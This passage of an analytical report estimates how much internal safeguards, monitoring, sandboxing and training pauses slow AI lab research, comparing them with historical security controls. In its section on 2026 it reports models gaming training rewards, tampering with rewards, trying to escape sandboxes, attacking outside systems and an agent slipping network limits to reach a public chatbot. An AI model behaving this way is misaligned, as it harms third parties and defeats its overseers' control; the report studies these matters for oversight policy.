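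A lab's staff have less reason to look elsewhere, since their employer's models are among the best available. A strict filter could change that for particular tasks. A virologist whose questions the company's model won't answer might turn to an open-weight model on a personal computer, much as Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM 5.2. Hugging Face did this openly. If an employee did it quietly, the lab would have no record of the conversation, but it would have one if the employee had used an unfiltered company model with logging.

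### How much of this applies to AI labs?

The findings on interruption should apply almost directly, because the NIST participants did similar work and there's no reason to think AI researchers are more patient. The findings on workarounds should apply too, since large numbers of Claude Code users have already switched off permission prompts.

The time that software teams spend waiting is a fair guide to what a lab would lose through approvals and access requests, but it could greatly understate what a biologist would lose to a blocking classifier. Code review and Meta's freezes mostly postpone work, and a sound change gets through in the end, whereas a classifier can stop a piece of work altogether.

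Agents also change how much waiting matters. A researcher with eight agents can turn to the other seven while one agent's work awaits approval, so each delay matters less than it would to a researcher with only one, who may have little else to do. The time people have for review then becomes the limit. Suppose each agent finishes a change every two hours, and each change needs 15 minutes of human review. Each agent then requires seven and a half minutes of review per hour, so eight agents fill one person's time. A ninth would add nothing to the output unless someone else helped to review or the lab stopped checking every change. A rule that took up 8% of Google developers' time in 2016 could therefore become the main limit on a lab's research without becoming any stricter.

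Research code also differs from the code in most of these studies. An early Google employee told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review when it moved from a research codebase, built for quick prototypes, to one that future engineers would have to read and maintain. Much of a lab's experimental code is closer to those prototypes. If a researcher will soon discard a script, it hardly matters whether a colleague finds it readable, so mandatory review would take about as much time and bring less benefit. Sadowski and colleagues did not interview any research scientists, or any developers who worked with specialist security reviewers, the two groups whose experience would be most useful to a lab.

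The biggest difference is the harm the controls are meant to prevent. Meta could evaluate its model because severe faults happen every day. The harms a lab fears most, such as a stolen model or a sabotaged training run, are much rarer. Suppose each lab has a 1% chance of such a disaster every year, and a control would halve it. If five labs used the control for ten years and five others did not, there would be about a 47% chance that neither group had a disaster. A DORA-style comparison would then show slower work and no disasters prevented, even though the control had halved the risk.

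Labs would learn more by planting dangerous changes and counting how many reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its study of permission prompts. They could measure the time lost in the same experiment.

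## What happened when other sciences put controls on their own researchers?

Few sciences have measured their output before and after tightening controls on researchers. The best example is American research on dangerous pathogens, where the money spent per published paper rose two- to fivefold after new security laws in 2001 and 2002. The laws probably caused only part of that rise. A shutdown at a nuclear weapons laboratory in 2004 gives some idea of one-off costs, and wartime secrecy orders on patents show what can happen when researchers can't share results. All these controls were much more restrictive than a filter on staff requests, so none of the figures applies directly to an AI lab.

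### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, and 22 people fell ill, five of whom died. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act that October and a bioterrorism act the following June. Until then, laboratories had to register with the government only if they shipped or received "select agents", which are pathogens and toxins listed as potential weapons. The new laws required laboratories to register if they possessed select agents, limit who had access to them, and submit the names and fingerprints of those people for a background check.

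Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, looked for the laws' effects in the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. They counted research papers per million dollars of US research funding, leaving out papers the rules would not affect, such as review articles. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia but is not a select agent. The table uses the study's averages as given in Morse (2015), *Pathogen Security*, and the last column is calculated from them.

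| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold |

The reported two- to fivefold rise in cost per paper is the total increase for anthrax and Ebola, the two regulated organisms. Papers on *Klebsiella*, which faced no new security rules, also became about 1.5 times as expensive. If anthrax and Ebola research would have followed the same trend without the laws, the remaining increase is about 3.7-fold for anthrax and 1.5-fold for Ebola. Each dollar then bought 73% fewer anthrax papers and 34% fewer Ebola papers than expected from that trend.

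### What else could have raised the cost

That calculation assumes that the laws were the only thing that changed for anthrax and Ebola but not for *Klebsiella*. Funding almost certainly changed too, because the government put much more money into research on possible weapons after 2001. A surge like that can lower papers per dollar by itself, since new teams take years to publish and the most promising experiments may already have had funding. If a field's budget grows fivefold while its papers only double, papers per dollar fall by 60% even without new rules.

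Morse adds that the study did not consider what kind of research people were doing. Experiments on primates in high-containment laboratories cost far more than work in a dish, so a shift towards them would raise the cost per paper. Universities had also begun to charge more of their researchers' salaries to grants, though this should have affected *Klebsiella* research too. Morse is not a neutral critic, because he worked at the agency that regulates human pathogens and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, but his objections are still good. Dias and colleagues also acknowledged that their data were soft.

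Another reason for caution is that the cost per paper rose far more for anthrax than for Ebola, although both were select agents under largely the same rules. Ebola researchers already worked in the highest-security laboratories, so the laws may have added less to their burden. Anthrax may also have attracted more of the new funding after the attacks. The published averages can't separate these explanations.

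Interviews do suggest that the rules caused some of the increase. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant reports that some researchers told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. They had to record precise volumes even when moving drops of a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Research money also went to cameras, guards and walls. In surveys from 2004 and 2005 that Morse cites, about 40% of select agent researchers said they had used research funding for required security upgrades.

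Walls and cameras are mostly one-off costs, while guards and paperwork are running costs. Papers per dollar doesn't separate the two, so the study can't show how much of the loss would have continued after the building work was finished.

Background checks fall in between, because each person waits once but a laboratory keeps hiring. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, got clearance for its highest-security laboratory in about a month in 1998. By 2010, she told Grant, newcomers were waiting six to nine months for access to the lower-level laboratory where they trained. Some of that wait came from stricter programmes that government agencies had added to the requirements of the two laws, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* notes.

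### Who left, and who worked together

Dias and colleagues found that the number of authors and papers grew after 2002 as the new money arrived, although the most common fear had been that the rules would drive scientists away. But many of the newcomers didn't stay. Turnover rose among anthrax and Ebola authors but not among *Klebsiella* authors. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. Anyone who replaced a departing researcher had to go through clearance.

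The complaint came up again after 2012, when the government tightened the rules for the most dangerous agents, partly in response to the finding that the anthrax in the 2001 letters had presumably come from a federal laboratory. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *Fast Track Action Committee Report* (2015), many of those consulted said that students and established researchers were leaving for unregulated organisms, "although no data were provided". Several also said their institution had at least one full-time employee working on compliance. A company with thousands of staff could absorb that cost much more easily than a team of ten.

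The effect on collaboration was mixed. After 2002, more organisations took part in anthrax and Ebola research, and they worked together more. Papers with both American and foreign authors became more common for Ebola but less common for anthrax, though the decline was only in research that did not require live, dangerous bacteria. The laws probably did not cause that decline directly, since they put the heaviest burden on people who kept the live bacteria.

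Counting joint papers can miss delays, though. Researchers told Dias and colleagues that their partnerships had survived but that exchanging organisms, especially with foreign partners, had become much slower. Hensley had spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany. The sample had been taken from an American soldier who died of the infection. Other countries had passed similar laws by then, so the American rules were not the only obstacle.

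### Which pathogen rules seemed worthwhile

Researchers objected to some rules more than others. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators said the government should regulate these agents, and respondents considered the background check the most effective part. The vial-by-vial inventories were much less popular. Critics told the National Science and Technology Council that a thief could take an invisible amount from any vial and grow as much as they liked without changing the count. They also thought a mismatch was far more likely to come from a bookkeeping error than from a theft. The council's committee recommended keeping the inventories but no longer asking laboratories to measure quantities.

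It is hard to tell how much the rules improved security. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Investigators confirmed one loss in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed the package. But there are no comparable records from before the laws, when thefts may also have been very rare.

### The shutdown at Los Alamos

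On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helps maintain America's nuclear weapons, suspended all work not designated as critical. Two classified computer disks had gone missing, and a laser had partially blinded a student who wasn't wearing eye protection. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later examined how much the shutdown had cost.

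Managers sorted the laboratory's 384 activities by risk. Almost all of the 341 low-risk activities, such as administration and unclassified computer work, restarted within about a month. Most of the 18 riskiest restarted between October and February. A few operations that had continued under special supervision did not return to normal until May 2005.

Los Alamos National Laboratory put the cost of its stand-down at $121 million, while the agency that oversees it gave an upper limit of $370 million. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) explains that neither figure is accurate, because nobody had recorded how staff spent their time. The laboratory estimated what share of each unit's work was at each level of risk and counted only the share that was still suspended. The agency counted a whole unit as shut until its last activity resumed. If a unit had daily labour costs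 of $10,000 and a tenth of its work was still suspended, the laboratory would count $1,000 a day and the agency $10,000.

Los Alamos spent about $2 billion a year, so the estimates equal about three and ten weeks of its normal spending. The true cost was probably nearer the lower figure. GAO calculated that the laboratory's estimate would have been about $155 million if it had included all the administrative work that supported suspended activities, and the agency's officials said their own figure was too high. But neither estimate included the cost of later delays or of fixing more than 3,000 problems that staff were allowed to leave until after restarting.

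Reconstructing the records from October onwards would have taken staff another 16,000 hours, so the agency dropped the idea. An AI lab that pauses some of its work, as Anthropic did in the summer of 2026, could avoid this problem by having staff record lost time under a separate code from the first day.

Programme managers said almost all the important programmes had caught up by the end of September 2005. Scientists had used some of the time to write papers and clear a backlog of safer work, and managers had put the most urgent experiments first. But some teams caught up by dropping less important tests or leaving less time to study the results, and these cuts would not appear as lost output unless a later test went wrong.

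The shutdown also held up work outside Los Alamos. The laboratory couldn't send components and data to Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, and this probably set back an inspection programme there by a year. The Air Force learned that a manufacturer had recalled a part used in Los Alamos's satellite sensors, but couldn't discuss it with the laboratory during the shutdown. AI teams also depend on one another's code and results, so pausing just one team could cost a lab much more than that team's salaries.

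SecurityInfoWatch reported in 2005 that an investigation had concluded the disks never existed. The shutdown still had some value, since staff found 430 safety and security problems that they had to fix before restarting. But this one-off effort gave less lasting protection than managers probably hoped. GAO's *Nuclear Security* found that Los Alamos appeared not to have sustained its security improvements, and the lab had another significant breach in 2006.

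### Secret patents in the Second World War

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret, and could stop considering their patent application. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war, covering inventions from radar to synthetic rubber, and cancelled most of those still in force on 30 November 1945. Inventors who disobeyed could lose their patent rights, be fined up to $10,000 and be imprisoned for up to two years.

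Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study how secrecy had affected research. Officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret inventions directly with public ones would mislead. Gross instead compared secret patents filed early in the war, which stayed hidden for years, with those filed near its end, which stayed hidden for months, measuring each group against public patents of the same age and type.

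Among inventors without government research contracts, longer secrecy meant less follow-on invention. Relative to comparable public patents, secret patents filed in 1945, which stayed secret for less time, were about 13 percentage points more likely to be cited at least once than those filed in 1940. Most of this gap came from patents that other inventors filed three or four years later, and the gap then faded. Other inventors still built on the ideas that had been kept secret longer, but they started later.

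Gross found no such effect for government contractors, who could ask permission to share secret inventions with others working on the war. This sharing could explain the difference, though contractors also differed from other firms in many ways. If it does, secrecy does much less harm when the people most likely to build on the work can still see it.

Firms also changed what they worked on. If the Patent Office had ordered secrecy for an extra tenth of a firm's wartime applications in a field, the firm was about 2.7 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the late 1940s. The effect was strongest for small firms and those without government contracts, and it lasted until at least 1960. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, although Gross thinks the pattern among small firms points to less research.

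The orders seem to have kept secrets. New technical words from secret patents rarely appeared in books or other patents before 1945, and then their use jumped. Gross doesn't measure research per dollar, so the study can't estimate the ongoing cost of secrecy. It also can't establish how much the orders reduced American invention as a whole.

### Why a classifier should usually cost less

Pathogen researchers worked under several controls at once. Under the current rules, a laboratory with the most dangerous agents needs three physical barriers, an alarm system, continuing checks on its staff and screening for visitors. Leaving the customers' classifier on for an AI lab's staff would require none of this. The classifier already exists, can run on very little computing power, and would rarely be noticed by most employees. A false block usually wastes minutes, far less than the months a background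 check could take.

The wartime orders also hid whole inventions from almost everyone who might have built on them, whereas a researcher blocked by a classifier can still discuss the problem with another team and use its results. Los Alamos is an even worse guide to a classifier's effect, because its managers stopped nearly all normal work, while a classifier blocks individual requests.

An AI lab's biosecurity team is a possible exception, because the pathogen rules slow cleared scientists but let them keep working, while a classifier may block the team's questions outright. The team's productivity loss could be as large as any found in the pathogen study.

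Some other controls at an AI lab could resemble the pathogen rules more closely. If a lab made new staff wait seven and a half months for access to its best model, those who stayed for three years would spend about a fifth of that time without it. They could use a weaker model while they waited, so they would lose less than a fifth of their output.

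## What did tighter internal controls cost the labs in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up weeks of work in 2026 to tighten their internal controls. OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models, for about three weeks in total, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to other work for part of the year. Most of the lost time went into securing computer systems and repairing faults in training, and very little came from applying customer-facing safeguards to staff. Most of the loss was one-off. Neither company has published a total. Anthropic has also tested how much extreme security would slow its work but hasn't released the results.

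### Anthropic's reassignments and freeze in the spring

The first loss Anthropic disclosed was small. In February it undid three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. In this training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results. The model had started to earn rewards by fooling the scoring. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code when nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic changed the tasks and went back to a version saved before the model learned the habit.

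Anthropic began a much larger effort in early April, after deciding that its models were now a target for well-resourced attackers and that its staff were using autonomous agents on a scale its access controls weren't built for. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its old work, and most had gone back by early summer.

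If all 150 engineers were away for two to three months, Anthropic lost about 25 to 38 years of their normal work. But these engineers would otherwise have been building products, so the effect on research was much smaller. The size of that effect depends on how many researchers moved and for how long, which Anthropic hasn't published. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers that moved 50 of them for ten weeks would lose about 1% of its research labour for the year. It could lose more if those 50 included people other teams depended on.

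According to Anthropic, the reassignment started more than three months before it disclosed the security incidents in July, so most of the reassignment's cost would have arisen without them. 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, instead presents the reassignment as a remedy for those incidents.

Some of the spring's changes still affect staff. Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold customer data or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing network traffic by default. Researchers who need a blocked connection presumably have to request it and wait.

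In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments, which are sets of tasks with rules for scoring them. Staff had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them. Some training runs had also accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which Anthropic tries to avoid because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. During the freeze, which lasted about a month, one group rebuilt the underlying software while the people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it. Anthropic flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

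Anthropic describes the month-long freeze as a halt to changes, which is less drastic than a halt to training. The staff who would have made new environments spent the time repairing old ones, and they would have had to do some of those repairs eventually.

The repairs probably made the models better too. In an experiment, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that it knew were exploitable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's released models. A lab that skipped the repairs might therefore save a month and then have to undo part of a training run, or throw it away. Counting the whole month as lost research would overestimate the loss.

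The freeze did create ongoing work, because new environments now have to meet an agreed specification and people have to review those that the automated checks flag. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms, much as users of coding agents approve dangerous commands. It is making flags harder to dismiss, so each one will probably take longer to review.

### Anthropic's pauses in the summer

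After its models broke into real systems during tests, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It used the time to add a classifier that stops escape attempts and to move its riskiest tests into better-isolated sandboxes. Both kinds of evaluation were running again by 31 August.

Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training environments had lasted several weeks when Axios published *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most training had resumed by then, but some environments were still waiting for human review and others for a better classifier. Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes.

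Anthropic hasn't said how much of its training these environments accounted for, so the output lost to the pause can't be calculated. If they supplied a fifth of the training and stopped for four weeks while everything else continued, the loss would equal about six days of normal training. The loss could be larger if the riskier environments taught the most valuable skills, which is plausible because tasks that involve running code and using networks tend to be both riskier and more useful.

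Only one change in Anthropic's August account comes close to applying customer safeguards to employees. The company was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than the new standard. These controls should slow down very few people, because staff with a good reason to use weaker protections could presumably still get permission, and restoring the standard protections would do little to hinder anyone who had weakened them by mistake.

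### OpenAI's pauses

In its first pause of the summer, OpenAI cut off staff access to its long-running model after the model misbehaved. Before restoring limited access, the company added the session monitor, built new tests, did further alignment training and gave users more control. Staff could presumably use other models in the meantime.

The first training pause came in late July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two stoppages. The company stopped running its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a restricted way to execute code fairly quickly, then went through the affected projects one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.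 On 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones.

Another restriction began on 7 August, when OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. A model at this level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

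Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the new environments first, so other research probably lost more time. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had also shifted resources towards safety, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people moved.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the plainest public admission by a lab that internal controls have slowed its research. But OpenAI gave no figure, and since it was under criticism for a security failure, it had some reason to emphasise how much it had sacrificed.

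The second training pause came in September, after an agent used a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions to contact a public chatbot. Micah Carroll, one of the company's preparedness leads, said, "All inference for our most capable models remains stopped" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Inference means running a trained model, so this would include researchers' everyday use. 千龙网 describes a narrower stoppage, covering training, evaluation and inference that involves tools. Staff had evidently lost at least some access, though, because OpenAI later announced that it had resumed internal use of its most advanced models as well as training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. ChatGPT customers were unaffected.

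BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agent reached the chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, and training resumed on 1 October. The second pause therefore lasted between six and 11 days. Including the two-week pause in the summer, training stopped for 20 to 25 days, or about 5% to 7% of a year.

OpenAI didn't necessarily lose the same share of its year's research. Researchers could run smaller experiments, analyse earlier results or help with the security work. Most of the important programmes at Los Alamos caught up after a much longer shutdown. But the 20 to 25 days leave out the Astra projects and the large run that stayed on hold for longer. They also leave out the training run that produced the September incident. OpenAI decided to abandon that run and replace it with a new one, according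 to 千龙网. If the run was nearly finished, OpenAI could have lost more by abandoning it than from the pause. OpenAI doesn't appear to have said how far the run had got.

Training resumed without internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments, which the company tested by having its strongest models try to escape. These environments are likely to be an ongoing expense, because a model learning to do research online needs a substitute for the internet that somebody has to build and keep up to date. The testing also benefited others, because the models found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

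### Slower releases and later training

In November, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. The Anthropic spokesperson added that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Neither statement, as reported, gives the length of a delay.

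A slower release mainly costs a lab revenue, because its researchers may already be using the model, as Anthropic's staff do with Model 2. A delay to pretraining is more likely to slow research, because staff can't test, adjust or use a model that doesn't exist yet. The team may recover some of the time by improving its data or the model's design while it waits.

Mills also reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. That would change the cost of applying customer safeguards to staff, because a lab would have to build or adapt the blocking classifiers for its staff alone.

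### Few of these were safeguards on staff

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's safeguards into stages. It lists sandboxes under research, alignment testing and close monitoring of models under internal deployment, and protection against misuse under external deployment. The measures both companies took in 2026 mostly fit this pattern. They were meant much more to contain models and keep out attackers than to stop employees from asking for something dangerous.

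The table sorts the measures by their main purpose. "General security" includes containing models during training and tests.

| Company and measure | Main purpose | One-off or running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undid three days of training | Repair of training | One-off |
| Anthropic moved engineers and researchers and stopped most new features | General security | One-off |
| Anthropic limited access to sensitive systems and outgoing traffic | General security | Running |
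| Anthropic froze changes to training environments | Repair of training | One-off, followed by stricter reviews |
| Anthropic paused evaluations and higher-risk training environments | General security | One-off |
| Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most internal agents | Safeguard on staff use | Running |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining of a recent model | General security | One-off |
| OpenAI cut off access to its long-running model | Safeguard on staff use | One-off, followed by monitoring |
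| OpenAI paused training for two weeks | General security | One-off |
| OpenAI paused Astra projects until they met new rules | General security, partly staff use | One-off |
| OpenAI stopped training and internal use in September | General security, partly staff use | One-off |
| OpenAI expanded monitoring of training, evaluations and Astra | General security, partly staff use | Running |
| OpenAI removed internet access from frontier training | General security | Running |
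| OpenAI adopted requirements that could slow releases | Not specified | Running |

Only two of the 14 measures were purely safeguards on staff use, and both dealt with what agents might do. None of the 14 filtered subjects such as biology or hacking, or held employees to the customer usage policy. The pauses of 2026 therefore don't show that customer-facing safeguards would cripple a lab's research.

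Nine of the 14 costs were mainly one-off, but a one-off cost can recur. OpenAI paused training twice in three months and has said it may do so again, according to 千龙网. If a lab loses three weeks to pauses every year, they are better treated as a running cost. A lab can reduce this cost by building the controls earlier. Both companies stopped work partly because they were adding protections to training and tests that were already under way.

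OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it was checking. At that rate, a lab with a fixed number of chips that spent all its computing on monitored inference would have to do about 17% less inference. If monitored inference took up half of its computing, the lab would have to cut its work by about 9% overall. Research output would probably fall by less, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first.

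This is far more than a customer filter needs. The best of Anthropic's weapons classifiers seems to add less than 1% to the computing needed to run a model. OpenAI's system needs more partly because it uses powerful models to investigate suspicious cases and read an agent's work from start to finish. The 20% is an average, and OpenAI noted that the overhead varied substantially among training and evaluation workloads. It doesn't appear to have published a separate figure for the coding agents that staff use every day.

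### Anthropic's test of extreme security

Anthropic has tried to measure directly how security affects productivity, though for controls much stricter than those applied to customers. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's safety roadmap, lists several ambitious security projects the company said in February it might take on. One was a small-scale "mock secure research environment" to test how its main work would run under extreme security and "what the productivity impact would be". The environment would have isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and strict physical security.

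Another candidate would have made everyone at the company, including researchers, use models through an interface like the one customers' software uses, without direct access to the weights. That would have made it easier to apply customer filters to research, because every request would pass through one place. In April, Anthropic instead picked the secure environment and a method for proving that an answer came from a particular set of model weights.

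The first phase of the secure-environment project was to list the necessary components and produce a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Anthropic postponed the deadline from 15 May to 30 September to put people on more urgent security work. At the same time, it said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years. It thought powerful AI might arrive in that period, so networks that took longer to build could come too late.

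Anthropic reported that by 19 October it had built a prototype and looked at which systems would take longest to change if it cut its work off from outside networks. It had put most of its effort into prototype environments, where it ran workloads to test "what productivity cost they'll incur". It had left out the physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon and had started to introduce other controls from its list.

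The doubts Anthropic expressed in May could still be right despite these plans. A system that only runs a finished model needs few outside connections, whereas researchers constantly bring in new code and data and move results between systems. Anthropic could isolate the systems that run finished models fairly soon and still be years from isolating the ones its researchers use. It's unclear from the October update whether Anthropic's view of full isolation has changed.

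Neither Anthropic's update nor the archived goals say how much slower the work was, which workloads the company tested, or whether the tests included people as well as automated jobs. The update mentions the list of controls but not the preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, and says only that the company "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the goal. Employees may know more, because Anthropic gives all full-time staff the full roadmap and removes some details from the public version.

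Cutting a lab off from outside networks should slow most researchers far more than a filter that rarely stops them, so even a rough figure for that slowdown could serve as a generous upper limit on how much the filter slows them. The limit wouldn't hold for a virologist, who might work quite well on an isolated network if the model there answered questions about viruses.

The figure would be more useful if Anthropic reported time spent setting up the environment separately from time lost while working in it. Automated workloads can show how much longer a job takes or how often a missing connection makes it fail, but not how long people wait for access or how many ideas they drop because trying them has become too much trouble. To measure those losses, Anthropic would need some of its researchers to do their normal work in the secure environment for several weeks.

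## How large is the total loss likely to be?

Applying customer-facing safeguards to everyone at an AI lab might make the same research take about 3% more staff time. This figure is illustrative, because it depends on inputs that nobody has measured, and it could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 20%. Most of the loss comes from tasks that a filter blocks completely. The lab's progress would probably slow by less than the lost staff time suggests, because it also depends on computing power.

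### How much does AI speed up a lab's research?

The productivity lost to a blocked request depends on how much the model would have helped. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI makes its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The company is less confident about this than it was before, because the models are outgrowing its best internal benchmarks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If the judgement is right, taking AI away from Anthropic's researchers completely would slow their work by less than half. A filter that stops only some of their requests should slow them much less.

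Staff report much larger gains in their own work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a survey in which technical staff estimated that they were about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Their answers varied widely, and the figure is a geometric mean, which a few very large answers distort less than they would an ordinary average.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their effect on work, is sceptical of such surveys. It reviewed an earlier one that Anthropic had used to judge the risk from automated research. METR found that the results provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to answer accurately.

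In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google DeepMind's own AI research, although AI had automated some parts of that research with people still involved.

DeepMind's researchers may depend on AI even if their pace has stayed the same, because progress may be getting harder, with AI making up the difference. Zvi considers this explanation for the fairly steady trend in Anthropic's models but finds it a bit of a stretch. If it is true, losing the models would slow researchers down, even though adopting them never visibly sped up the work.

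Randomised trials avoid some of the problems with surveys. In early 2025, METR let experienced open-source developers use AI on some tasks but not on others, and the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A second trial, which started in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less among the 47 new ones. Both of these estimates are uncertain enough that AI may have saved no time.

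In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated an overall speed-up of 6%. The estimate was 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

METR thinks the true gains were larger, because developers kept the tasks where AI would help most out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Coding agents have also improved a lot since then, so the saving at a lab today is probably larger than 18%.

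Gains appear to be larger in 2026. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 contributors to the code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In the last quarter of 2025, 7% of their working days produced work that Epoch AI estimated at 12 hours of effort or more. By the second quarter of 2026, the share was 25%. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it doesn't show how much of the rise came from AI.

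### Why a fourfold gain on tasks is a smaller gain in progress

People use AI partly for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might have a model build an interactive dashboard in ten minutes instead of a day, but the dashboard may not matter much to the project. METR (2026) therefore asked 349 technical workers both how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable their work had become. The median answer was three times for speed and between 1.4 and two times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question. Even the value figures may be too high, since developers in METR's first trial overestimated how much time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points.

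AI also speeds up only part of the job, which limits the total time it can save (Amdahl's law). Dubach (2026) puts writing code at 25% to 35% of software development. If AI halves coding time and changes nothing else, the whole job takes only 12.5% to 17.5% less time.

AI researchers are also limited by computing power, which they need to find out whether an idea works at scale. A team with ten times as many ideas can't make ten times the progress if it has the chips to test only a few more of them. This is partly why Anthropic estimated in April that its staff's fourfold gain in productivity made overall progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace would take a gain of about 40-fold.

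We can use those figures to roughly convert staff productivity into progress. If a 40-fold productivity gain doubles the pace of progress, and every doubling of productivity helps by the same proportion, each doubling speeds up progress by about 14%. A fourfold gain is two doublings, so it speeds up progress by about 30%. Anthropic did not itself assume equal proportions, which is a simplification.

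Some apparent gains turn out to be smaller when checked. When Anthropic followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating the same code to get a lucky measurement. Work like this uses computing power and may look productive even though the researcher learns nothing from it.

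### Time lost to false blocks

A simple formula gives the time that a researcher loses to false blocks:

Time lost per day = actions per day × false-block rate × time to recover from each block

If a researcher and their agents take 200 checked actions a day, the safeguard wrongly stops 0.4% of them, and each block wastes five minutes, the loss is four minutes a day, or about 0.8% of an eight-hour day. Anthropic measured the 0.4% rate for its own staff's agents in auto mode, but the 200 actions and the five minutes are invented.

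The estimated loss varies a lot with the type of filter. The researcher would lose 30 seconds a day at the 0.05% rate of Anthropic's best weapons classifiers on customer traffic, and about 17 minutes at the 1.74% rate of an early version in 2025.

Five minutes per block may be too high an estimate for an agent, which often finds another route without anyone noticing the block, and too low for a person who loses their train of thought. If each block took 20 minutes to recover from, the daily loss would rise from four minutes to 16, or 3.3% of the working day.

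### Tasks that lose the model's help

Some tasks are blocked however a researcher words the request, so the five-minute figure doesn't apply to them. The loss from these tasks depends on *d*, the share of working time that staff spend on them while the model is helping, and *s*, how many times longer they take without that help.

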